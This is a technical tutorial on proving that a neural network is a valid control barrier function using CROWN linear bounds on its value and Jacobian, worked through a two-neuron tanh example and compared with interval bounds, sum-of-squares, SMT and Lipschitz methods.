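# Verifying a Learned Barrier Function with CROWN Bounds on a Neural Network's Value and Jacobian

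## What has to be proved about a learned barrier function

A barrier function is a scalar function of the state of a dynamical system. Its sign separates safe states from the rest, and its rate of change along the system's motion shows that the system cannot leave the safe ones. Control engineers use barrier functions to keep cars a safe distance apart and walking robots on their footholds. Finding one for a complicated system is hard, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it because a network can represent safe sets of very irregular shape. Training produces only a candidate. Before anyone relies on it, somebody has to prove that it has the defining properties at all of the infinitely many states in a region.

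The CROWN algorithm computes linear lower and upper bounds on a neural network's output that hold for every state in a given ball or box. The inequalities to be proved with these bounds come from control theory.

### Staying inside a set

One example is an inverted pendulum, a light rod one metre long with a one-kilogram mass at the top and a motor at the pivot. Its state x consists of the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The control input u is the motor's torque, which must be between −3 and 3 newton-metres. The dynamics, meaning the rule for how the state changes, are θ' = ω and ω' = 9.81 sin θ + u. They fit the general form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, with f(x) = (ω, 9.81 sin θ) and g(x) = (0, 1). If the rod must never lean more than 30 degrees, the allowed set consists of the states with |θ| ≤ 30°, and all other states are forbidden.

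Failure is unavoidable from some allowed states. With the rod at rest at 25 degrees, gravity pulls it over with a torque of about 4.1 newton-metres and the motor can supply only 3, so the rod will pass 30 degrees whatever the controller does. Starting in the allowed set therefore doesn't guarantee staying in it. The engineer wants a smaller set inside it that is forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. For a system with a control input, this means that some allowed choice of input keeps the trajectory inside.

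### The two conditions

A control barrier function describes such a set through the sign of a single number. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition, and verification papers split what follows from it into two conditions. Write J(x) for the Jacobian of B, the row of its partial derivatives, and U for the set of allowed inputs. The separation condition is

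B(x) < 0 for every forbidden state x.

The invariance condition is

max over u in U of J(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x with B(x) ≥ 0.

The product J(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) is the Lie derivative, the rate at which B changes when the system is at x and the controller applies u. The function α is an extended class-K function, which means it is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0. Suppose B is continuously differentiable, satisfies both conditions and has a non-zero gradient wherever B(x) = 0. Then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose input always satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the set B(x) ≥ 0.

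The definition of Ames and colleagues imposes the inequality on a larger domain around the safe set, so if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the same controller steers it back. Verifiers usually drop this requirement and check only the states with B(x) ≥ 0. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does the same.

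Neither condition applies to allowed states where B is negative, so a network that outputs −1 everywhere satisfies both, even though its safe set is empty. If the system has to start from particular states, the proof must also show that B(x) ≥ 0 on all of them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition.

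The term α(B(x)) gives the system freedom away from the boundary of the safe set. On the boundary, B is zero, so α(B(x)) is zero and B must not decrease. Inside the set, B may fall at a rate of up to α(B(x)). Earlier definitions required B to have a non-negative Lie derivative throughout the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, argued that this is too restrictive in the interior. In adaptive cruise control, one of their applications, if B measures the spare distance to the car in front, forbidding any decrease in B would stop a car from ever closing a gap, however wide.

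A verifier needs a specific α, and the usual choice is linear, α(s) = as with a > 0. The inequality is then B' ≥ −aB, which gives B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−at), so B stays positive along any trajectory that starts with B > 0. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) shows that this choice loses little generality. If some α works, and it is neither infinitely steep just above zero nor flat just below it, then a function with one slope for positive values and another for negative ones also works. A larger a weakens the inequality everywhere inside the safe set but does not change it on the boundary.

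### Checking only the boundary

The condition can also be stated without α. Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a system without inputs, the set B(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when the Lie derivative is non-negative at every state with B(x) = 0, provided the gradient of B does not vanish there. With a control input, at each boundary state some allowed u must make the Lie derivative non-negative. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) verify this version in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*. Checking only the boundary saves work because it is much thinner than the set it surrounds. But nobody can write down exactly where a network equals zero, so their method first covers the boundary with small boxes and then checks the condition throughout each box.

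The proviso about the gradient is easy to overlook. Suppose B(x) = −x³ and the state drifts to the right at constant speed, x' = 1. The safe set is x ≤ 0. At its edge, x = 0, the Jacobian −3x² is zero, so the Lie derivative is zero and the inequality holds, yet the system crosses the edge. The version with α can also hold despite this, since α(s) = 3s^(2/3) satisfies the invariance inequality on the whole safe set. That α is infinitely steep at zero. With any linear α, the inequality fails close to the edge, which correctly reveals that the system leaves the safe set.

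*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires the Lie derivative to be strictly positive on the boundary (in the sign convention used here). This rules out a vanishing gradient there, because the Lie derivative is zero wherever the Jacobian is zero.

### What a verifier has to bound

The separation condition depends only on the network's value, but the invariance condition also depends on its Jacobian. The value is needed to decide whether x is in the safe set and to evaluate α(B(x)). The Jacobian is needed for the Lie derivative, which for the pendulum is (∂B/∂θ)ω + (∂B/∂ω)(9.81 sin θ + u). The best torque u is 3 or −3, depending on the sign of ∂B/∂ω, so the choice of input also depends on the Jacobian.

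In discrete time the derivative disappears. If F(x, u) is the next state, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, require in effect that some allowed u gives

B(F(x, u)) ≥ (1 − a)B(x), with a between 0 and 1.

The condition uses B only at the current state and the next state. With a = 1, it requires only that the next state be safe. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the dynamics are also a neural network. The value of B at the next state is then the output of one longer network, and ordinary bounds on that output are enough.

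The set B(x) ≥ 0 may consist of several separate pieces. In discrete time, a trajectory can jump from one piece to another, which a continuous trajectory cannot do. This is harmless if the separation condition holds everywhere. If only one piece lies inside the allowed set, one must also prove that no jump from it reaches another piece, and Vaisi and colleagues add a condition for that.

### A running example

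A system with one state variable is enough to show every step of the verification. Let

B(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, with x' = −x.

B is a neural network with two hidden tanh neurons. Its graph is a hump that reaches 1.02 at x = 0, crosses zero at |x| ≈ 1.53 and levels off towards −0.5 on both sides. The safe set is therefore roughly |x| ≤ 1.53. The system has no control input, and its state decays towards zero. The states of interest run from −3 to 3, and those with |x| ≥ 2 are forbidden.

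We can check both conditions by hand here. B falls as |x| grows, so its largest value on the forbidden states is B(2) = −0.27, and the separation condition holds. The Jacobian is J(x) = tanh²(x − 1) − tanh²(x + 1), which is positive for x < 0 and negative for x > 0, so the Lie derivative −xJ(x) is never negative. With α(s) = s, the left side of the invariance condition is −xJ(x) + B(x), and its smallest value on the safe set is 1.02, at x = 0. The Jacobian is zero at x = 0, but B is far from zero there. On the boundary the Jacobian has size 0.74, so Nagumo's proviso also holds.

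B thus satisfies the conditions for a barrier function with a margin. If a verification method fails to prove that B is valid, the method's bounds are too loose.

### Why samples prove nothing about the states between them

A typical training procedure, such as that of Mulagaleti and Del Prete, samples finitely many states, measures how much the candidate violates the conditions at each, and adjusts the weights until the average violation is close to zero. Even a loss of exactly zero proves only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. A later test on fresh samples also proves nothing about states outside the samples.

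How badly this can go wrong is easy to see in the running example. Add two more tanh neurons that contribute

tanh(10⁷(x − 2.5) + 1) − tanh(10⁷(x − 2.5) − 1).

This is a spike at the forbidden state x = 2.5. It raises B there from −0.41 to 1.12, so the network labels a forbidden state as safe. The interval around the spike where B is positive is only about a third of a millionth wide. A million evenly spaced states between −3 and 3 are six millionths apart, and none of them falls in that interval, so the loss on them stays zero.

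Training would rarely produce weights of ten million, but with more state variables, a grid check can miss a violation even without such extreme weights. In ten dimensions, a grid of a million points has only about four along each axis, and almost all of the region is far from any of them.

Checking a barrier function at sampled states can prove it valid only with an assumption about the states between the samples. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) restricts the search to monotone barrier functions, for which checking the extreme points of each cell in a partition is enough to verify the whole cell. Another possible assumption is a limit on how fast the function can change. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead compute the loss from sets of states, using guaranteed bounds on the network's output over each set, so that a loss of zero proves the barrier function valid.

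### Over-approximation and its three outcomes

Guaranteed bounds of this sort are over-approximations. For a given region, a method computes an interval that contains every value the expression takes there, and possibly other values. If the worst value in the interval satisfies the inequality, the condition holds at all the infinitely many states in the region. If the worst value violates the inequality, the check is inconclusive, because the expression may not take that value at any state in the region.

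The crudest such bound is enough for the running example. For x between 2 and 3, tanh(x + 1) is at most tanh 4 = 0.999 and tanh(x − 1) is at least tanh 1 = 0.762, so B(x) is at most 0.999 − 0.762 − 0.5 = −0.26. This proves the separation condition on the whole interval. The true maximum is −0.27, so the bound is nearly tight.

Now suppose the forbidden states began at 1.54 instead. B is still negative on all of them, with a maximum of −0.005, but the same calculation on the interval from 1.54 to 3 gives an upper bound of +0.006. The bound combines the largest value of one neuron, at x = 3, with the smallest value of the other, at x = 1.54, even though x cannot equal both at once. The condition is true, but the calculation does not prove it, so the result is inconclusive.

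If the forbidden states began at 1.5, the condition would be false, because B is +0.017 at x = 1.51. Refuting the condition requires either a concrete state like this one or bounds showing that every state in some region violates it. A bound on the wrong side of zero is not by itself a refutation.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on CROWN, returns one of the same three outcomes: "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to control problems. The verifier first looks for a violating state by gradient descent and computes bounds if it finds none. A region passes the invariance check if the lower bound on the left side of the inequality is non-negative. It also passes if the upper bound on B is negative, because the region then lies outside the safe set, where the condition doesn't have to hold.

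If the invariance condition is violated at a state with B(x) > 0, this shows only that the chosen α fails, and a steeper one might succeed. A violation at a state with B(x) = 0 is more serious, because every allowed input then drives the system out of the set.

A method is sound if it never reports a false condition as proved, even if many of its results are inconclusive. Vaisi and colleagues' algorithm may return no certificate, but they argue that this is acceptable in practice because the algorithm starts from a network already trained to be a barrier function, so a proof probably exists.

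### Other ways to verify

Linear bounds are not the only route to a proof, and each of the alternatives gives up something different.

Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is non-negative by using semidefinite programming to find a way to write it as a sum of squares. It generally applies only when the dynamics and the barrier function are both polynomials. That excludes tanh networks, and also the pendulum unless one replaces sin θ with a polynomial.

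Mixed-integer programming can encode networks of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A binary variable indicates whether each neuron is on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, so the encoding is exact. The method is limited to piecewise-linear activations and, according to Li and colleagues, to relatively shallow networks. A ReLU barrier function also has no derivative at its kinks, which complicates the invariance condition.

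Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept nearly any formula. The solver searches for a state that violates a condition, and if none exists, the condition holds. Whether such a state exists is undecidable in general for formulas with sines, so dReal, the solver that most work on barrier functions uses for nonlinear problems, answers a slightly weaker question. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) sets out the theory. The answer "unsat" proves that no violating state exists, while "δ-sat" means that a violation exists if the numbers in the formula may shift by up to δ, a small tolerance that the user picks. In the second case, the candidate may be invalid, or it may be valid with very little margin. SMT solvers also scale poorly. Vertovec and colleagues found dReal hundreds of times slower than linear bounds on the networks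 where it finished at all.

The last alternative is to return to samples and add a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that B changes by at most L times the distance between two states. The weights of the running example give L = 2. At x = 2.5, B is −0.41, so B is negative at every state within 0.2 of that point, and enough such overlapping intervals cover the forbidden states. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the same idea for the discrete-time invariance condition. They allow a spacing between samples equal to the margin by which the samples satisfy the condition, divided by a rate built from the Lipschitz constants of B and the dynamics. To prove invariance alone, they can space the samples more widely deep inside the safe set, where the margin is larger.

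The method needs no information about the network's structure beyond L, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the spacing doubles the number of samples in one dimension and multiplies it by about a thousand in ten dimensions. A single global constant is also pessimistic. Between x = 2 and x = 3, the slope of B never exceeds 0.41 in size, about a fifth of the limit set by L = 2. Linear bounds avoid much of this pessimism because a verifier computes them separately for each region, using the values the neurons can take there.

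## Bounding the network's value over a ball of states

CROWN gives two linear functions that bound a network B from below and above on a ball of states. A short formula gives the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one over the ball, and B must stay between these two numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the algorithm in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to prove that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. The algorithm does not require the inputs to be images, so for a barrier function, the state at the ball's centre replaces the original image and the other states in the ball replace the changed images.

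### What interval bounds lose

The calculation that proved inconclusive for forbidden states from 1.54 to 3 used interval bound propagation. This method computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. To bound a neuron's input from above, it uses the upper bound of every incoming value with a positive weight and the lower bound of every one with a negative weight. ReLU and tanh are increasing, so applying them to the bounds on a neuron's input gives the bounds on its output. The method takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

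Interval bound propagation does not track how neurons depend on one another. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs x and −x, and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs, so its input is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. For x between −1 and 2, the first output lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval bound propagation puts the sum between 0 and 3. The true maximum is 2, because no state makes both neurons active. CROWN can find this maximum because it bounds each output by lines in x, and the x terms partly cancel when the bounds are added.

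### Two lines around a ReLU neuron

Suppose a neuron's input y lies between l and u for every state in the ball. These limits are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. CROWN replaces the neuron's activation function with a line above it and a line below it, which need to bound the function only between l and u.

For ReLU, the choice is trivial when the interval doesn't contain zero in its interior. If l ≥ 0, the output equals y throughout, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0 throughout. In both cases one line describes the neuron exactly. An interval with l < 0 < u contains the kink, and verifiers call such a neuron unstable. The line above it connects the two ends of the graph:

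ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

No other line above the graph is lower anywhere on the interval, because ReLU is convex. Below the graph there is a choice:

ReLU(y) ≥ λy for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

Here λ denotes this slope, which is called α in the literature, because α already denotes a function in the invariance condition. A slope of 0 is exact for negative inputs and a slope of 1 is exact for positive ones, so no single slope is best everywhere. The area between the line and the graph is λl²/2 + (1 − λ)u²/2, which is linear in λ and therefore smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. Zhang and colleagues set λ = 1 if u ≥ |l| and λ = 0 otherwise, which minimizes this area.

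This rule was the main advance of 2018. Fast-Lin, the strongest comparable method at the time, handled only ReLU networks and required the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. By letting the slopes differ, Zhang and colleagues could certify larger balls around images, with gains of 19 to 21 per cent on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26 per cent on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs. These figures are now of historical interest because later methods do not use a fixed rule for the slope.

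### The procedure

The network has m layers, and its input is the state, z₀ = x. The neurons in layer k have inputs yₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and applying the activation function to yₖ gives their outputs zₖ. The last layer has no activation function, so B(x) = yₘ.

1. Compute the range of each input in the first layer. These inputs are linear functions of x, so their ranges over the ball are exact.
2. Choose a line above and a line below each neuron's activation function, valid on that neuron's range.
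3. Move to the next layer. Treat each neuron's input as if it were the output of a shorter network, and bound it by substituting backwards to x. The results are the pre-activation bounds of that layer, and they determine its lines. Repeat this up to the last hidden layer.
4. Substitute backwards from B itself.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same backward substitution. Suppose that, for every x in the ball,

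B(x) ≤ Azₖ + c,

where A is a row of coefficients and c is a number. At the start k = m − 1, A = Wₘ and c = bₘ, and the two sides are equal. Now look at one neuron i in layer k, with coefficient Aᵢ. If Aᵢ is positive, the right side grows with the neuron's output, so replacing the output by its upper line can only increase the right side. If Aᵢ is negative, the right side is largest when the output is smallest, so the lower line has to go in. Let sᵢ and tᵢ be the slope and intercept of whichever line the sign selects, and let D be the row with entries Dᵢ = Aᵢsᵢ. The bound is now linear in yₖ. Inserting yₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ, which is exact, gives a bound of the original form one layer further back, with

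new A = DWₖ and new c = c + Dbₖ + A₁t₁ + A₂t₂ + …

After the first layer, zₖ₋₁ is the state x, and the result is an upper bound linear in x. For the lower bound, the selection is reversed, so positive coefficients take the lower line and negative ones take the upper line.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two resulting functions enclose the network's output at every state in the ball. Replacing an activation with a valid line can only loosen the bounds, so the proof needs every line to be valid. A line is valid as long as the neuron's input stays within its pre-activation bounds. The first layer's bounds are exact, so its lines are valid, so the second layer's bounds hold, and so on to the output.

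In the example with |x|, the first neuron's input runs from −1 to 2 and the second's from −2 to 1. Both have coefficient +1 in the sum, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) + (1/3)(2 − x) = (x + 4)/3.

At x = 2 the upper bound is 2, which is the true maximum. The lower bound is looser. The area rule gives the first neuron slope 1 and the second slope 0, so the lower bound on the sum is x, which falls to −1, while the true minimum is 0. Interval bound propagation gives the exact minimum but a loose maximum, so CROWN is not tighter in every case. Since both methods give valid bounds, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end, which here gives the exact range from 0 to 2.

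Substituting backwards from the output can also give tighter bounds than working forwards from the input. Suppose two linear neurons in a later layer both copy the output z of one ReLU neuron, and the network subtracts one copy from the other. CROWN works backwards, so the coefficients of z add up to 1 − 1 = 0 before it picks any line for the ReLU, and the bound is exactly 0. A method that works forwards and stores a pair of lines for every neuron gets its upper bound by subtracting the lower line of one copy from the upper line of the other, so that bound is above 0 wherever the two lines differ.

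Bounding every layer by its own backward pass takes more computation than bounding the output alone. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a running time proportional to m²n³. Their implementation bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Networks used as barrier functions are usually far smaller. For two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the size that Vertovec and colleagues used in most of their benchmarks, the formula gives a few million multiplications per ball, which matters only because a proof may need millions of balls.

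Some verifiers save time by computing the pre-activation bounds with interval bound propagation and using backward substitution only for the output. This is sound, but the pre-activation bounds are wider, so the lines bound the activation functions less tightly. Li and colleagues describe the recursive method, which runs a backward pass for every neuron, as the simplest and tightest option.

### The extreme values on a ball

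What remains is to find the largest value of a linear function Ax + c over the ball with centre x₀ and radius r. Every state in the ball has the form x₀ + rv, where v is a vector of length at most 1 in the chosen norm. Then

Ax + c = Ax₀ + c + r·Av.

Only the last term depends on the state. The largest value that Av takes over all vectors v of length at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of A, written ‖A‖\*. Replacing v by −v gives the smallest value, −‖A‖\*. So over the ball

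Ax₀ + c − r‖A‖\* ≤ Ax + c ≤ Ax₀ + c + r‖A‖\*,

and the function reaches both limits. CROWN uses the left one with the lower linear function and the right one with the upper linear function.

By Hölder's inequality, if the ball uses the p-norm, the dual norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the maximum norm and the 1-norm (the sum of absolute values) are duals of each other. The results for A = (0.3, −0.4) and r = 0.1 are as follows.

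| Norm that defines the ball | Shape in the plane | Dual norm of (0.3, −0.4) | Half-width of the range | Vector v that reaches the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | disc | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 0.05 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Maximum | square | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.07 | (1, −1) |
| 1-norm | diamond | max(0.3, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.04 | (0, −1) |

The half-width is largest on the square and smallest on the diamond because, for the same radius, the square contains the disc and the disc contains the diamond, and a linear function varies more on a larger set. A common mistake is to use the ball's own norm instead of its dual. On the square, this would give a half-width of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 instead of the true 0.07, and the resulting bounds would be unsound.

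State variables often have different units, so using a single radius for all of them makes little sense. For the pendulum, 0.1 radians and 0.1 radians per second are not comparable. A box gives each variable its own half-width rᵢ. The half-width of the linear function's range is then |A₁|r₁ + |A₂|r₂ + …, which can also be computed by using the sign of each coefficient to choose an endpoint of that variable's interval. α,β-CROWN works on such boxes. Vertovec and colleagues use simplexes, which generalise triangles, and evaluate the linear functions at the corners, where their extreme values always lie.

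### Two lines around a tanh neuron

ReLU is linear except at one kink, while tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues give rules for three kinds of interval.

If l ≥ 0, tanh is concave on [l, u], so the chord joining the ends of the graph lies below the curve, and the tangent at any point d in the interval lies above it. The tangent has slope 1 − tanh² d, and the midpoint is a common choice for d. If u ≤ 0, tanh is convex on the interval, so the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.

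An interval with l < 0 < u needs more care because neither rule works on the whole of it. For the upper line, start at the left end of the graph and find the line through it that touches the curve at a point d ≥ 0. The condition is

(tanh d − tanh l)/(d − l) = 1 − tanh² d.

This has no closed-form solution, but bisection finds d quickly. If d > u, the chord replaces this line. Similarly, the lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at a point d ≤ 0, and the chord replaces it if d < l. On the interval from −1 to 1, the upper line touches the curve at d ≈ 0.46 and has slope 0.816. It reaches 0.87 at y = 1, where tanh is 0.76.

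A numerical search finds d only approximately. For the upper line, the tangent at any point to the right of the exact d is still valid, but the tangent at a point slightly to the left falls below the curve near l, so a careful implementation rounds d to the right. Because any point to the right of d is valid, the tangent point is a free parameter for the upper line, like the slope λ for ReLU. The same rules apply to the sigmoid and the arctangent, which have the same shape as tanh.

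### A plausible line that is wrong

The rule for mixed intervals can't be shortened to always using the tangent at the left end as the lower line. That tangent lies below the curve throughout the convex part, but it can cross the curve farther right. On the interval from −1 to 1 it stays below, reaching only 0.08 at y = 1, where tanh is about 0.76.

On the interval from −0.1 to 5 it fails badly. The tangent at −0.1 has slope 0.990, so at y = 5 it reaches

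−0.0997 + 0.990 × 5.1 = 4.95,

where tanh is 0.9999. The supposed lower bound is almost five times the true value. The correct lower line on this interval is the chord, which climbs from −0.10 to 1.00 with slope 0.216.

A verifier with this error would report false results as proved. Consider tanh(y) − 0.5y on the same interval. Using the tangent as the lower line gives a lower bound that starts at −0.05 and rises, so the verifier would certify that the expression never falls below −0.05, even though its value at y = 5 is −1.5.

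In the preprint by Vertovec and colleagues, the appendix on activation functions uses the tangent at the left end as the lower line for tanh, and the tangent at the right end as the upper line, whenever l < 0 < u. This formula is unsound on lopsided intervals like this one. For the sigmoid, the same appendix uses two lines parallel to the chord that touch the curve from below and above, which is sound. The tanh error may be only in the text, and the published verification results depend on what the code computes.

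The gap between tanh and a line with slope s, where 0 < s < 1, can be largest or smallest only at the ends of the interval or at the two points where the curve also has slope s, y = ±artanh √(1 − s). A line is therefore a valid bound over the whole interval if it is on the correct side of tanh at both ends and at whichever of those two points lie in the interval. Checking the right end alone shows that the tangent at −0.1 is not a valid bound.

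### The running example between 1.4 and 1.6

The running example is B(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5. The ball with centre 1.5 and radius 0.1 is the interval [1.4, 1.6]. B decreases throughout this interval, from B(1.4) = 0.1037 to B(1.6) = −0.0480, so its exact range is [−0.0480, 0.1037].

There is one hidden layer, so the pre-activation bounds are exact. Both intervals are positive, which puts both neurons in the concave part of tanh. Each gets its chord as the lower line and the tangent at its midpoint as the upper line. Written as functions of x, the four lines are:

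| Neuron | Range of its input | Lower line (chord) | Upper line (tangent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x + 1) | 2.4 to 2.6 | 0.98635 + 0.02676(x − 1.5) | 0.98661 + 0.02659(x − 1.5) |
| tanh(x − 1) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45850 + 0.78550(x − 1.5) | 0.46212 + 0.78645(x − 1.5) |

The first neuron has coefficient +1 in B and the second has −1. The upper bound therefore combines the tangent of the first neuron with the chord of the second:

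B(x) ≤ 0.98661 − 0.45850 − 0.5 + (0.02659 − 0.78550)(x − 1.5) = 0.02811 − 0.75891(x − 1.5).

The lower bound combines the chord of the first neuron with the tangent of the second:

B(x) ≥ 0.98635 − 0.46212 − 0.5 + (0.02676 − 0.78645)(x − 1.5) = 0.02423 − 0.75969(x − 1.5).

In one dimension every norm is the absolute value, so the ball formula adds 0.1 × 0.75891 to the first constant and subtracts 0.1 × 0.75969 from the second. This gives the CROWN range [−0.0517, 0.1040].

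Interval bound propagation uses only the values of tanh at the endpoints of its input intervals. The upper bound is tanh 2.6 − tanh 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.98903 − 0.37995 − 0.5 = 0.1091, and the lower bound is tanh 2.4 − tanh 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.98367 − 0.53705 − 0.5 = −0.0534.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −0.0480 | 0.1037 | 0 |
| CROWN | −0.0517 | 0.1040 | 0.0040 |
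| Interval bound propagation | −0.0534 | 0.1091 | 0.0107 |

CROWN's excess is a little over a third of that from interval bound propagation. Nearly all of it is at the lower end, where the tangent to the second neuron's curve, drawn at its midpoint, overshoots the curve by 0.0037. The difference between the methods is modest here because tanh(x + 1) is almost flat on this interval. One neuron therefore accounts for most of the variation in the output, and interval bound propagation loses little accuracy by ignoring the dependence between the neurons.

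This region contains the edge of the safe set, so no method could show that B has a single sign there. The verifier therefore has to check the invariance condition on this region.

With the forbidden states starting at 1.54, interval bound propagation gave an upper bound of +0.006 on B, so it could not prove that B is negative there. On the interval from 1.54 to 3, the input of the first neuron runs from 2.54 to 4, and CROWN takes the tangent at the midpoint, 3.27. The input of the second runs from 0.54 to 2, and CROWN takes the chord. The resulting upper bound on B falls as x grows, so its maximum is at x = 1.54, where it equals 0.99291 − 0.49299 − 0.5 = −0.00008. CROWN therefore proves in one step that B is negative on the whole interval. The bound is only just below zero, while the true maximum of B is −0.005, which suggests that the midpoint is a poor place for the tangent.

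### Choosing the lines by optimisation

The tangent to the first neuron could touch the curve anywhere between 2.54 and 4. Moving it to 2.54 makes it exact at the state where the upper bound on B is largest, and the bound drops to −0.0054, the true maximum. On the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, CROWN also returns the exact range, [−0.0480, 0.1037], if the upper bound uses the tangent to the first neuron at 2.4 and the lower bound uses the tangent to the second at 0.6.

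In a larger network, nobody can pick these points by hand, because the best line for one neuron depends on the lines for all the others. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) chooses the lines by gradient descent. For ReLU, each unstable neuron has a lower line with slope λ between 0 and 1, and every choice of slopes gives a valid lower bound on the network's output over the ball. Gradient descent searches for the slopes that make this bound as large as possible. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) calls the technique α-CROWN, after the usual letter for the slopes, and that name is still used.

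The method starts with the slopes from CROWN's fixed rule and computes the bound by backward substitution. Each operation in the substitution is differentiable except at isolated points, so the program can compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope. It moves the slopes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value, and repeats the process. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes taking a fixed number of these steps, then running one last backward pass with the best slopes. Each step requires a full backward pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out, so using twenty steps takes roughly twenty times as much computation. The bound is valid for whatever slopes the search has reached, so it remains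 sound if the search stops early.

In the example with |x|, slopes λ₁ and λ₂ give the lower bound (λ₁ − λ₂)x on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). CROWN's rule starts at λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, which gives −1 on the interval from −1 to 2. Gradient steps bring the slopes closer together, and once they are equal the bound is 0, the true minimum. This also tightens the next layer if the neuron that receives the sum is a ReLU neuron. With a lower limit of −1, that neuron is unstable and needs separate upper and lower bounding lines. Raising the limit to 0 makes it active throughout, so one line describes it exactly.

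*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy method for solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The program confines each unstable ReLU neuron to the triangle between its upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1. A linear programming solver finds the best bound these triangles allow, but it is slow and runs poorly on graphics processors. Xu and colleagues point out that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes for CROWN's lower lines give the same bound as the solver. Their method can also give a tighter bound than the solver, which keeps the triangles fixed, because it adjusts the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds, and tighter pre-activation bounds shrink the triangles.

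The bounding lines do not have to be optimised. Vertovec and colleagues use fixed lines and split a region when the bounds are too loose. For tanh, they use the tangent at the midpoint when the interval lies on one side of zero, and for unstable ReLU neurons they use a lower line with slope 0. Whether it is better to use twenty backward passes to optimise the lines for one region or to bound twenty smaller regions depends on the problem. With two or three state variables, splitting takes little computation and the smaller regions improve every line in the network, but the number of regions grows quickly with the dimension.

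*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) constructs adjustable lines for activation functions beyond ReLU. The method verified more test cases than α-CROWN both before and after optimisation, even for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which α-CROWN has specially designed lines. However, its initialisation took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on most of the digit-recognition networks.

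### From layered networks to arbitrary formulas

CROWN as published in 2018 applies to a plain stack of layers, but a barrier condition also contains the dynamics, with sines, products and perhaps a second network for the controller. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extends CROWN to general computation graphs, and its software library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically. A computation graph breaks a formula into elementary operations and records which operations use which results. For sin(2x) + x, one node doubles x, the next takes the sine, and the last adds x.

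Backward substitution also works here, with one change. A value such as x in this formula can feed into several operations, and each contributes to its coefficient. The algorithm therefore visits a node only after visiting every node that uses its result, so that it can add up all the contributions. It then replaces the node with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the total. The algorithm can handle any operation for which we have valid linear bounds. The sine is convex between −π and 0 and concave between 0 and π, so chords and tangents bound it on either interval as they bound tanh.

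α-CROWN has no bounding lines for some activation functions, such as Mish, which combines an exponential, a logarithm, a tanh and a product. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, α-CROWN breaks Mish into these pieces, which makes the network effectively deeper and slows the computation. Each extra piece also adds its own relaxation error. This is a reason to train a barrier function that will be verified with an activation function the verifier supports directly, such as tanh or ReLU.

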